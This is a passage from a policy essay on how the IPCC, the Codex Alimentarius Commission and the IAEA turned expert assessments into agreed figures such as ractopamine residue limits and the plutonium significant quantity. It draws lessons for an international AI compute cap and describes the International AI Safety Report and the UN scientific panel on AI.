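When a government objects to a sentence, the authors explain the science behind it and may offer another wording. If the disagreement continues, the chair can call a short, informal discussion between the authors and any interested governments, which an author writing in ECO Magazine calls a "huddle". The group then brings a proposal back to the full meeting. Nobody votes; the rules ask delegations to make every effort to reach consensus, and a government that still disagrees can have its view recorded. In practice delegations seldom settle for recording their disagreement, and Hughes finds that disputed sentences may become vaguer or more ambiguous, or be removed.

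Accounts differ on how much power the authors have. Live Science says they can veto any text they consider inaccurate, and Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy* says they decide whether a government's amendment is scientifically correct. The written procedures give them less power, stating only that the chapters' lead authors "should be consulted" to keep the summary consistent with the full report. Hughes's account of what happens in practice supports the first two sources, since delegates look to the authors to judge whether a change fits the evidence.

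The authors can refuse to let a government write something the chapters contradict, but the procedures don't let them insist that a true sentence stay in. Even a full veto would not give them that power. A government that dislikes a finding is therefore better off pressing to have it removed than trying to change it.

Once the working group approves the summary, the IPCC's full membership cannot change it. The authors remain responsible for the chapters, but they may have to revise the chapters to match the summary and must list those changes in writing.

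The IPCC sent its *Draft Synthesis Report* (2001) to governments in July 2001 for approval that September. The approved text kept the draft's central point, that the definition of danger is a value judgement, but dropped a statement that climate change requires "a collective global determination and actions". It "examines possibilities" for abrupt and irreversible changes in ocean circulation and the ice sheets, whereas the draft explained that "possibilities exist" for them. It also has a new paragraph about balancing the risks of "insufficient or excessive action". The texts do not show who wanted the changes, and the authors may have made some of them in response to written comments.

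Some governments can use the process better than others. Delegates need arguments drawn from the report or the rules, so preparation begins at home, months ahead. Hughes cites a survey of governments' IPCC contact points in which 31.6% of respondents from developing countries and economies in transition had carried out no government review of any product of the Third or Fourth Assessments, compared with 12.5% from developed countries. About a third of those who drafted the summaries for the Fifth and Sixth Assessments were from the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

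### The country groups of 2014

The longest-running disputes have been about who should cut emissions. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only developed countries had accepted numerical limits. In 2014, while governments were negotiating the agreement that would replace it, they also had to approve the Fifth Assessment's summary on mitigation, meaning ways to limit climate change. The draft included figures showing emissions by country income group. In these figures, large emerging economies such as China were no longer grouped with the poorest countries, so a delegation could cite them in the treaty talks to argue that such economies should accept new obligations.

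Delegations had reason to expect this. Hughes describes a table from the previous assessment, the "Bali Box", that set out how developed and developing countries might share emissions reductions. Negotiators took it up at the 2007 climate conference in Bali, and it shaped their discussions even though they eventually rejected it.

The written comments on the 2014 draft show what each side wanted, though Hughes had to infer most of the positions because the published comments usually omit the country's name. In comments that matched the developed countries' position, governments asked for more about present and future emissions. In one, a government called it "biased and factually incorrect" to say that developed countries bore much of the responsibility, because developing countries had produced 48% of cumulative emissions from 1850 to 2010. China complained that the draft dwelt on 2000 to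 2010 and asked for long-term and per-person figures. In another comment, a government asked to delete a phrase about the rapid growth of emissions in countries without Kyoto limits.

The same data can support both positions. A 52% to 48% split in total emissions between developed and developing countries is a ratio of more than four to one per person if developed countries have about a fifth of the world's people. Authors cannot choose between those measures on scientific grounds alone, and even if they show both in one figure, they must assign countries to groups.

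Governments could not agree, so the figures by income group were cut from the summary. The approved version shows global emissions by gas and by economic sector. The income-group figures remained in the full report and its technical summary, which governments do not approve line by line, but many ministers and journalists never open those documents.

### "Welcoming" the 1.5°C report

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments committed to holding warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. They also invited the IPCC to report on 1.5°C of warming. In October 2018 they approved the report's summary, which found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting CO2 emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030.

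Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, a draft decision proposed "welcoming" the report. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked the word, which angered small island nations and other developing countries that wanted to give the 1.5°C goal more prominence. The four would accept only "noting" the report, which, unlike "welcoming" it, does not imply approval. The conference finally welcomed the report's "timely completion", without saying whether it welcomed the contents, and invited countries to use the report.

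None of this changed the text of the report. All four governments had been able to object to its summary in October, and by December they could contest only how warmly to receive it.

### Does approval distort findings or remove them?

Critics accuse governments of weakening the science. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* says that governments, some of them hostile to climate action, lobby the IPCC, but it makes this claim only in general terms and does not test it. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reports similar complaints from scientists, but also a study that found the summaries largely successful.

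The documented cases suggest that governments removed findings from the summary rather than distorted them. They took out a diagram in 2007 and the country groups in 2014, but the authors' findings survived elsewhere, and neither dispute made the summary contradict the full report. This is probably because the authors control the wording, so a delegation that wants a false sentence needs the agreement of the people who wrote the chapter. The 2001 changes were subtler. They replaced a statement that abrupt changes are possible with one that the report examines them, which removed the finding without making the sentence untrue.

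Galiani and colleagues used language models to compare the summaries with the documents beneath them and found the summaries stronger, the opposite of what one might expect if governments systematically toned down the science. However, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of government approval, because a summary differs from the technical summary partly through the authors' choices of what to highlight. A fairer test would compare each draft that governments received with the text they approved.

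Deleting a statement can still mislead, as the omission from the 2007 sea-level range did. Without disputing a panel's central estimate, a delegation that wanted a high compute cap could argue that a warning about danger at small amounts of compute rested on thin evidence and press to delete it. Every remaining sentence would still be true.

Defenders of approval argue that it commits governments to the result. Climate Service Center Germany says that by approving each sentence, governments explicitly acknowledge the scientific statements. The IPCC (2024) adds that the process makes the summary as direct, clear and unambiguous as possible, but this is hard to reconcile with the vaguer sentences that Hughes describes. Approval also does not always bring commitment. When governments approved the 1.5°C summary, the United States said that its acceptance did not imply endorsement of the findings.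 Two months later, in the Katowice dispute, governments failed to agree to endorse the report.

Governments seem to find it more awkward to deny findings they have approved. At Katowice the four governments objected to a verb, which is weaker than calling the findings false. For a compute cap, this modest benefit would help mainly against a state that had approved the estimate and later claimed that its scientists had never accepted it. Approval would do little to make the state accept the cap.

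### Where 1.5°C and 2°C came from

Governments did not take either of their temperature limits, 2°C and 1.5°C, from an IPCC finding that danger begins there. *Threshold, budget and deadline* traces the idea of 2°C as a "safe limit" to the 1990s and observes that the IPCC has never explicitly prescribed either limit, although its burning embers helped to establish the idea that a threshold exists. *A methodological framework to operationalize climate risk management* credits the embers with informing both the 2°C target that governments adopted in 2010 and the 1.5°C target of 2015. The embers can have informed the 2°C target without being its source, since the traffic-light diagrams had put the red light at 2°C a decade earlier. Mahony (2015), in *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity*, found that people used the embers diagram to argue both for and against the existence of a global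 danger threshold.

The science of 1.5°C largely followed the politics. Hughes reports that the figure attracted little scientific interest before the Paris Agreement. Governments named it, the IPCC assessed it at their invitation, and researchers then treated it as a legitimate target to study. The resulting report gave governments a detailed comparison of 1.5°C and 2°C, which they had lacked in Paris. It found that 70–90% of warm-water coral reefs would decline at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C. That is a strong argument for the lower limit, but 1.5°C would still not be safe for reefs.

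Neither 1.5°C nor 2°C follows from the embers diagrams without a further choice, such as which harms to prioritise. A limit of 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures is about 1.4°C above the 1990 level. On the 2001 diagram, that is partway through the change to red for unique systems and extreme weather, and below it for the other three columns. On the 2009 diagram, the first two columns are already red at that point, and the column for the distribution of harm is turning red. A limit of 1.5°C, about 0.9°C above 1990, is roughly where the first two columns turn red in 2009. Somebody who chose 2°C in 2001 because of unique systems and extreme weather would have had reason to lower it in 2009, while somebody concerned only with ice sheets could have kept it.

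## The Codex vote on ractopamine residues

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), both United Nations agencies, created the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to set international food standards that protect consumers and keep trade fair. A separate panel, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), advises the Commission on drug residues in meat. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries sentence by sentence, but they don't approve JECFA's assessments. They decide only whether to adopt the limits based on them.

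For a livestock drug, JECFA first estimates an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. It then uses data on how much meat people eat to recommend maximum residue limits (MRLs) for each tissue. A draft limit passes through eight steps, and at the last one the Commission's member governments adopt it, nearly always by consensus. Codex rules only on how much of a drug may remain in food, not on whether farmers may use it (UN News, 2012).

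Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle grow faster and leaner. It is a beta-agonist, a drug that acts on the same receptors as adrenaline, and large enough doses make the heart beat faster. The United States approved it for pigs in 1999, and Brazil and Canada also allow it. The European Union (EU) has banned beta-agonists as growth promoters since 1996 and refuses meat from animals given them.

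### From six volunteers to a residue limit

JECFA declined to set an acceptable intake for ractopamine at its first assessment because it could not identify a dose that had no effect on the body. It asked for more data, including data on people. Ungemach's *Ractopamine (addendum)* describes the data the committee had when it reassessed the drug in 2004.

Dogs and monkeys responded differently to the drug. A single dose of 2 micrograms (µg) per kilogram of body weight had no significant effect on dogs' hearts, but 50 µg per kilogram did, and the researchers tested no doses in between. Monkeys showed no effect at 125 µg per kilogram a day.

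The committee relied instead on a study of six healthy men, which the manufacturer, Elanco, had planned with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Each man took a placebo and then doses of 5, 10, 15, 25 and 40 milligrams, 48 hours apart, while researchers measured 14 aspects of heart function. Heart rate rose by about 20 beats a minute at 15 milligrams and by about 50 at 40 milligrams. One man dropped out after the 25-milligram dose because of its effects on his heart. The researchers saw no apparent response at 5 milligrams. JECFA took that dose, which is 67 µg per kilogram for a 75-kilogram man, as the no-effect level.

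JECFA then divided that level by two safety factors. The first was 10, because people vary, and the second was 5, to protect sensitive people and allow for the small sample:

67 ÷ (10 × 5) = 1.3 µg per kilogram of body weight per day, rounded to 1

A 60-kilogram person could therefore consume 60 µg a day. JECFA recommended limits of 10 µg per kilogram in muscle and fat, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. A 200-gram pork steak at the muscle limit contains 2 µg, which is 1/2,500 of the smallest dose the volunteers took.

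JECFA chose the safety factors rather than measuring them, so its acceptable intake already includes a judgement about how much caution is enough. With a compute cap, the experts' estimate would leave that judgement to the state, which would decide how much risk to tolerate.

### The European objection

When the draft limits approached the last step in 2008, the European Commission opposed them because EU law banned the drug. The Codex committee on veterinary drug residues noted that this was not a scientific argument and sent the limits forward anyway. The Commission then asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, whether there were scientific grounds for concern.

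The reply, EFSA's *Safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009), concentrated on the study of six volunteers. The researchers had designed it to choose doses for a larger trial, not to establish a dose without effect. It was not double-blind, and with six men it had less than a 20% chance of detecting a 10% change in the amount of blood the heart pumps. The usual 80% chance would have required about 60 men, so the absence of a visible response at 5 milligrams was weak evidence that there was none. The analysis also used measurements taken one hour after each dose, although many of the effects peaked later. All the men were healthy and aged between 19 and 26, and EFSA thought a safety factor of 50 did too little to protect people at higher risk.

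The acceptable intake depends heavily on which result one starts from, as dividing each candidate by the same factor of 50 shows:

| Starting point | No-effect level (µg per kg) | Divided by 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys, daily doses | 125 | 2.5 |
| Volunteers, smallest dose (JECFA's choice) | 67 | 1.3 |
| Volunteers, bottom of the 95% confidence interval for one heart measure | 35 | 0.7 |
| Dogs, single dose | 2 | 0.04 |

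Regulators usually divide animal results by more than 50, so the figures for monkeys and dogs are, if anything, too high. JECFA considered monkeys a better guide than dogs to effects on the human heart, while EFSA thought there was not enough data to tell. EFSA also tried to estimate the no-effect dose statistically from the volunteers' results, and the lower bound was zero.

EFSA declined to compensate for the poor data with a larger safety factor, because the result would have been more or less arbitrary. It concluded that the human study could not support an acceptable intake, and so could not support residue limits either. It did not find that the meat was dangerous, and it agreed with JECFA that ractopamine is unlikely to cause cancer.

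### Four years of deadlock and a two-vote majority

The Commission failed to adopt the limits every year from 2008 to 2011. China submitted its own measurements of residues in three breeds of pig, and JECFA reviewed them and found that its recommended limits still kept consumers within the acceptable intake (FAO, 2010). The American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which represents US interests in Taipei, reported that JECFA also thought lung tissue might need a separate limit. An informal negotiating group called the Friends of the Chair clarified each side's concerns but could not settle the dispute. When supporters pressed for a vote in 2011, members voted 68 to 59 against holding one, according to *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012).

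At the Commission's meeting in Rome in July 2012, Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for it to be secret. The US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that members voted 92 to 41 for a secret ballot, 68 to 64 to hold a vote on adoption, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. Seven members abstained, and the adoption vote would have been tied if one government had switched from yes to no. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) described the outcome as the product of a rigorous scientific assessment.

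Because the ballot was secret, outsiders know only the positions governments declared. The United States, Brazil, Canada, Costa Rica, Ghana and the Philippines supported the limits. The major meat exporters that used the drug wanted a global standard they could cite against importers that banned it. The proposed limits were stricter than American law, which allowed 30 µg per kilogram in beef and 50 in pork.

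The EU and China led the opposition. A copy of the EU's statement on 3tres3, a pig-industry website, also lists Russia, India, Turkey, Iran, Egypt, Kenya and Zimbabwe as opponents. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* points out that the EU and China together produce and consume most of the world's pork and forbid their own farmers to use the drug. Accepting the limits might have exposed those farmers to competitors who could raise lean pigs more cheaply. Many Europeans also had ethical objections to the drug's effects on animals. FDA records contained more reports of harm to pigs for ractopamine than for any other veterinary drug, although the FDA says such reports do not establish that the drug caused the harm.

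China's stated concern was organ meat, which is part of the traditional diet and holds more residue than muscle. The concern had some basis, because the limits cover only unchanged ractopamine, which in Ungemach's figures makes up less than a third of the identifiable residue in pig kidney. If the by-products that make up the rest were as potent as the drug, 100 grams of kidney at the limit would contain the equivalent of about 30 µg, or half the daily allowance of a 60-kilogram person. That is still within the allowance, as JECFA had found when it reviewed China's data.

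### What the vote changed

Codex limits are recommendations, but they matter in disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules presume that a national food-safety measure based on a Codex standard is lawful, while a country with a stricter rule has to justify it scientifically. Food Safety News therefore expected the WTO to be much more likely to rule against bans on ractopamine once a limit existed. The limit passed by a majority of two votes, but by analogy with a 2002 case about the labelling of sardines, it had the same legal weight as one adopted by consensus. In that case, the WTO's appeal judges accepted that a standard could count as international without consensus, and Alemanno and Capodieci see good reasons to extend the ruling to food safety.

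The bans continued. eFeedLink's *EU against international limit on ractopamine* (2012) quotes a European Commission spokesman saying after the vote that the EU would go on refusing meat with ractopamine residues. That October, EU ministers adopted conclusions regretting that Codex had set a standard by such a slim majority. An earlier draft of the conclusions, the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), proposed that Codex be able to suspend a standard at the last step until members reached consensus. Some delegations wanted to require a large majority for any vote. American officials, whose side had won, also thought that voting should be a rare exception.

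Russia adopted zero tolerance for ractopamine in imported meat, which put about $500 million of American exports at risk, and then banned American beef and pork over the drug. China's ban was still in force in October 2019, according to Food Safety News' *JBS USA drops ractopamine amidst trade opportunities with China* (2019). By then, African swine fever had killed so many Chinese pigs that JBS, one of the largest American pork producers, stopped buying pigs raised on ractopamine so that it could sell to China. Smithfield, which is Chinese-owned, had already banned the drug on its own and its contractors' farms.

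In 2026 Argentina withdrew its permission to use ractopamine in pigs. La Nación's *Celebramos esta decisión* (2026) reports that the country's pork industry had asked for the ban, even though its farmers did not use the drug, because the EU and other export markets prohibit it or have not authorised it. Importers have thus changed what exporters do by refusing to buy, while the Codex limit has not opened the three markets that mattered most in 2012.

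A compute cap adopted by a narrow majority would be in a weaker position than a Codex limit adopted the same way. A country that rejects a Codex limit mainly affects its own consumers and trading partners, and each importer can still enforce its own rule at the border. An outvoted state that trained a model above the cap could endanger every other state, and those states could not protect themselves by refusing to buy the model.

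### Doubt about the evidence or a settled policy

The US delegation wrote that the opposition rested mainly on consumer concerns and that JECFA had resolved the scientific questions, except for lung tissue. The order of events supports the first claim, because the European Commission objected on the basis of its ban before it had any scientific opinion to cite, and then asked for one.

Zilpaterol, a similar drug for cattle, is a better test because EFSA had much less to criticise. JECFA set its acceptable intake at 0.04 µg per kilogram, 25 times lower than for ractopamine. EFSA called JECFA's approach "comprehensible" in its *Review of proposed MRLs, safety evaluation of products obtained from animals treated* with the drug. It also found signs of higher mortality in cattle, but could not clearly link them to the recommended doses.

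The EU, China, Thailand and Norway still opposed the zilpaterol limits. Thailand said it could not vote for them because its own law prohibited the drug, according to Agri-Pulse's *US gets partial victory in vet drug battle with EU, China*. The Codex Commission adopted the limits in November 2023 by 88 votes to 49. The EU kept its position even after the main scientific objection was gone, which is strong evidence that its policy did not depend on the state of the science.

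In 2012 the EU also tried to stop JECFA from evaluating the drug zilpaterol, arguing that the work would be wasted because the EU would block consensus on any limit. The United States replied that experts should assess a substance before anyone judged it, and the Codex Commission put zilpaterol on JECFA's list. A state determined to avoid a low compute cap could use the same tactic, arguing that a panel should not assess a particular capability because governments would never agree on a limit.

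However, the EU's motives do not make EFSA's criticism wrong. The volunteer study's sample size and purpose are documented, and JECFA itself had earlier refused to set an acceptable daily intake because it lacked a no-effect level. JECFA's later review of the Chinese data concerned residues in pig tissue, so it added no data on the human heart. EFSA also rejected the suggestion that ractopamine causes cancer, which would have been the most useful charge for someone looking for a pretext.

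EFSA was right that six young men could not establish a precise no-effect level. JECFA was probably right that meat within the limits is safe for most people, because a normal portion contains far less ractopamine than any dose that had a visible effect. The risk to people with heart disease is harder to judge. The study behind the acceptable intake included none, and an earlier trial had found that ractopamine infusions made such patients' hearts beat faster and harder, as they did in healthy volunteers. The two bodies differed over what to do when the data are poor. JECFA applied a safety factor and set a limit, while EFSA held that no limit could be justified, which left the ban in place under EU law.

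The EU was partly open about its other reasons. The ministers' draft conclusions cite ethical concerns about animal welfare alongside scientific uncertainty, and insist that Codex should weigh non-scientific factors too. But a dispute about heart measurements was easier to take to the WTO than one about how Europeans want farmers to treat pigs. JECFA's method also made it easy for both sides to avoid discussing risk. It sets an acceptable intake without estimating how likely harm is at or above that level, so no government had to say what probability of harm it would accept.

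## The IAEA's significant quantity of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. To plan inspections, it has to decide how much missing material would matter. It calls that amount the significant quantity and defines it as the approximate amount from which nobody can rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. Experts recommended the figures in 1977, and the agency still uses them. The main ones appear in the IAEA's safeguards glossary:

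| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Other uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The last two values are higher because a state would have to process those materials further before it could use them in a weapon.

### From a treaty phrase to a number

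The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. Governments on the IAEA's Board approved a model inspection agreement that year. Its objective for inspectors was to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time, but it gave no figure for the quantity or the time.

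In 1975 the agency's Director General set up an expert group to advise on such questions. Carlson, who chaired the group from 2001 to 2006, describes it in *SAGSI*. The Director General picks its members from governments' nominees. They serve as individuals, but most work for the organisations that run their countries' nuclear safeguards, and their governments take a close interest in what they do. The group's reports are confidential to the Director General and his staff, so even the Board doesn't see them.

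The experts proposed their figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them as such, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). An IAEA (1983) booklet on safeguards says the main weights came from a 1967 United Nations report on the effects of nuclear weapons and include an allowance for material lost in manufacturing. The agency applied these weights to a wider range of material than the UN estimate had covered. It also acknowledges in the booklet that the figures could not be deduced from physics alone and that policy played a part in choosing them. Because the experts' reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell how much policy influenced the choice.

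### How the number drives inspections

The significant quantity determines how small a loss of nuclear material inspectors should be able to notice. The agency combines it with three other figures: how quickly they should notice, with what probability, and how often they may raise a false alarm. It doesn't limit how much material a country may hold, so a government can own tonnes of plutonium as long as inspectors can account for it.

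Heinonen (2017), a former head of IAEA safeguards, explains that inspection goals have two components. The quantity component covers the work needed to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over an accounting period, usually a year. The timeliness component covers the more frequent visits needed to rule out a sudden diversion. The standard goals are to detect a diversion within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months if it has, and a year for material that needs further processing. The agency allows more time in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity. Heinonen writes that in practice the agency gives more weight to the quantity component.

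The size of the significant quantity matters less at an ordinary power reactor, where inspectors count fuel assemblies and aim to notice if a single one is missing. One assembly contains at most about half a significant quantity of plutonium. Plants that handle powders and liquids are harder to check, because every measurement has some error. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) gives a simplified example of a small fuel plant where 15 kg of plutonium gets stuck in the equipment each year. If the operators can measure the stuck material to within 10%, the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. It takes about five years to approach 8 kg, the point at which the agency would become seriously concerned. With a significant quantity of 1 kg, the agency would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out in the first year.

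The IAEA also uses the significant quantity as a unit for adding up different materials, so 80 kg of plutonium and 250 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium each count as ten significant quantities. In its report on inspections in 2019, the IAEA (2020) stated that the 131 countries with individually designed inspection plans held 97% of the nuclear material under comprehensive agreements, measured in this unit. If the agency halved the significant quantity for plutonium, every country's plutonium would count for twice as much.

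### The case for an eightfold cut

In 1994 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut its significant quantity to 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233 and to 3 kg for highly enriched uranium. The agency had acknowledged that countries with nuclear weapons could build one with less than the significant quantity, but treated this as a special case. Cochran and Paine replied that much of the relevant knowledge had become public and that several countries without nuclear weapons, such as Germany and Japan, had advanced nuclear industries. They also argued that a cautious agency would set its value well below the minimum needed for one weapon, because a state could take material from several sites.

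They pointed out that American regulators already used smaller numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied its strictest security rules from 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235, a quarter and a fifth of the IAEA's values. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those rules are meant to prevent theft as well as to account for material. The IAEA noted in 1983 that a system designed against thieves and terrorists might reasonably treat a smaller amount as significant. Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) likewise attributes the US Department of Energy's figure of 4 kg for plutonium to different assumptions about the adversary.

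Cochran and Paine treated the significant quantity as a claim about the minimum amount needed for a weapon. Moore considers that a common misreading, since the definition refers only to an approximate amount. But even on Moore's reading, if a state could make a weapon from half a significant quantity, inspections designed to detect the loss of a whole one could miss the loss of the material it needed.

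In press reports that Cochran and Paine reprinted, the physicist Richard Garwin suggested lowering the plutonium value to 4 kg or somewhat less. William Quirk, a weapons expert at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, thought a reduction made sense if it was affordable. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos, called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake", because it wasn't clear that terrorists could use less material. His objection missed the point, because IAEA inspections are mainly meant to detect diversion by governments. Cochran and Paine had the stronger case that the value was too high, though perhaps by a factor of two rather than eight.

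### Why the values stayed

IAEA spokesman David Kyd told the Wall Street Journal that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said, and those states preferred the higher values partly because lower ones would make inspections much more expensive. He estimated that the $68 million the agency spent on inspections each year could easily double.

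Bruno Pellaud, the head of safeguards, was more guarded in his reply to Cochran and Paine. He wrote that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly and, after considering all the factors, including the cost of inspection, had never found sufficient justification to change them. Cost is a good reason for a government to accept a less sensitive inspection system, but it has no bearing on how much plutonium a weapon needs. By using one number both for the amount a weapon needs and for the sensitivity of inspections, the agency made it hard to see how much risk its members were accepting.

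Pellaud also argued, more convincingly, that detection is a matter of degree, since an inspection designed to notice the loss of 8 kg still has some chance of noticing the loss of 4 kg. The agency had more urgent problems too. The exposure of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 had shown that a country could hide whole facilities, and Carlson calls undeclared activity the greatest single challenge for safeguards. Extra money might well have done more good in finding such activity than in counting declared plutonium more precisely. Even so, the agency could have corrected the quantity and openly accepted a lower probability of detecting its loss, which need not have cost more.

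The nuclear industry had its own objections. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., whose British parent company extracted plutonium from used fuel, accused the critics of trying to shut that business down and said plants would need new instruments throughout. Her suspicion was understandable because Cochran did want the world to stop using weapons-usable material commercially, but his motives had no bearing on whether 8 kg was too much. She also argued that nobody had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site. That is poor evidence that the number was right, because a system that was too lax might also have found no diversion.

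Pellaud promised that a proposal for a stronger system would go to the Board in March 1995, after a study that included the effects of changing the values. The reforms that followed improved the agency's ability to find undeclared activity but left the values unchanged. In 2003 and 2004 the expert group reviewed the detailed inspection criteria, and in 2005 the IAEA told its member states that the group had found them basically sound, with room for improvement. In *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, Larrimore, who helped write the criteria, recalls proposing changes in 2009 to several other inspection parameters, including the deadline for detecting a diversion of low enriched uranium, and notes that the agency could still take them up. Larrimore adds that countries with large nuclear programmes felt over-inspected and kept pressing for greater efficiency.

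The 2022 edition of the glossary, which Moore quotes, still has the 1977 values. Moore estimates that cutting the plutonium value from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. That is a politically charged proposal for an agency chronically short of money. The cost of a change is uncertain, because neither Moore nor Kyd shows a calculation and Kyd's claim that costs would double was a response to a much larger cut.

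The significant quantity probably lasted because inspection practice came to depend on it. Inspectors needed a defined amount to plan their visits, and an approximate figure from a respected source was good enough to begin with. The agency then based its inspection criteria and budgets on that figure, and the resulting visit schedules became part of its arrangements with each country. Anyone who later wanted to change the figure had to show that it was wrong and that correcting it was worth the expense. They also had to persuade the governments that would pay for the extra inspections and whose plants would undergo them.

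The agency could have replaced the values at any time without a treaty amendment, because the model agreement contains only the phrase "significant quantities" and no values. It had called the values provisional, but it had set no date for a review and no test that would trigger one. A compute figure might also go unrevised once laws and inspection budgets depend on it, even if negotiators describe it as temporary.

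The timeliness goals show similar compromises. The agency's glossary links them to the time a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon components, but Cochran points out that the one-month goal is longer than the agency's own estimates of that time. He adds that inspections are less frequent than even these goals require, because of limited resources and resistance from member countries.

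### How far the comparison with compute goes

The significant quantity and a compute threshold both use something measurable to stand in for a dangerous ability. The IAEA said it concentrated on nuclear material partly because inspectors could detect and measure it accurately, and because in the early years it was scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries. Much the same is true of the computing power needed for the largest training runs, which is concentrated in the data centres of a few companies. In both cases the input is an imperfect guide. The IAEA recognised that the loss of one significant quantity might matter a great deal in one country and very little in another, and two developers can get very different models from the same amount of compute.

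The phrase "cannot be excluded" in the nuclear definition would also suit AI developers, who often cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous capability. But the phrase gives no probability, so governments could not use a figure defined that way to work out caps that match the risk they tolerate.

The physics behind the nuclear values is stable, and countries with nuclear weapons know from their own tests roughly how much material a weapon needs. If the plutonium value was eight times too high in 1994, most of that error had been there since 1967. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how much compute it takes to produce dangerous AI capabilities, and that amount falls as algorithms improve. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Bengio and colleagues cite, a compute figure that was exactly right when governments adopted it would be eight times too high within about one to three years.

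An outdated compute cap would also do more harm than an outdated significant quantity. A state that diverts 4 kg of plutonium breaks its agreement, and inspectors might catch it. But a developer that trains a dangerous model just below an outdated cap breaks no rule, so inspectors would have no grounds to stop it even if they measured its compute perfectly.

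## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Training compute has no equivalent of the IAEA, which had experts who could propose a number and inspectors who needed one. But two international groups of scientists already assess what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. One group writes the *International AI Safety Report*, and the other is a panel whose members the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Neither has published an estimate of danger-onset compute, but states that wanted an agreed one would probably turn to one of these groups or copy its design.

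### The Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The IPCC's reports inspired the project, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement by Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

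The procedure borrows little from the IPCC. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, more than 30 writers draft the chapters, and outside specialists comment on the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the governments' nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers use the comments they find appropriate. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the report assesses, all reviewed the 2026 draft. Like governments, they could comment but not insist on changes.

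A UK government notice of July 2025, also titled *International AI Safety Report*, says the nominees will also share and promote the findings in their own countries. Some are officials, such as Canada's Chief Science Advisor, and others are university professors. Nominating someone to do this commits a government to much less than approving an IPCC summary does, so the government can ignore the findings without contradicting itself.

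The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, including China, but none from the United States, which had backed the 2025 edition. Bengio confirmed that Washington had declined to support the new one. The most likely reason is the Trump administration's general refusal to let international bodies shape AI policy, which its delegate set out at the UN the same month. That objection does not apply well to the Safety Report, because the UN does not produce it and it makes no policy recommendations. Researchers at American universities still helped write the report, so losing US support hurt its standing more than its expertise. A US negotiator could now truthfully say that Washington had not endorsed it.

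### The UN panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says in its July report that its mandate comes from General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and present their findings to governments at a separate meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly asked for an annual report that synthesises and analyses existing research, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The Panel could therefore assess estimates of the amount of compute at which dangerous capabilities begin, but others would have to publish those estimates first.

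The UN's telecommunications agency, its technology office and its cultural organisation, UNESCO, reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. Most members are AI specialists, but Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

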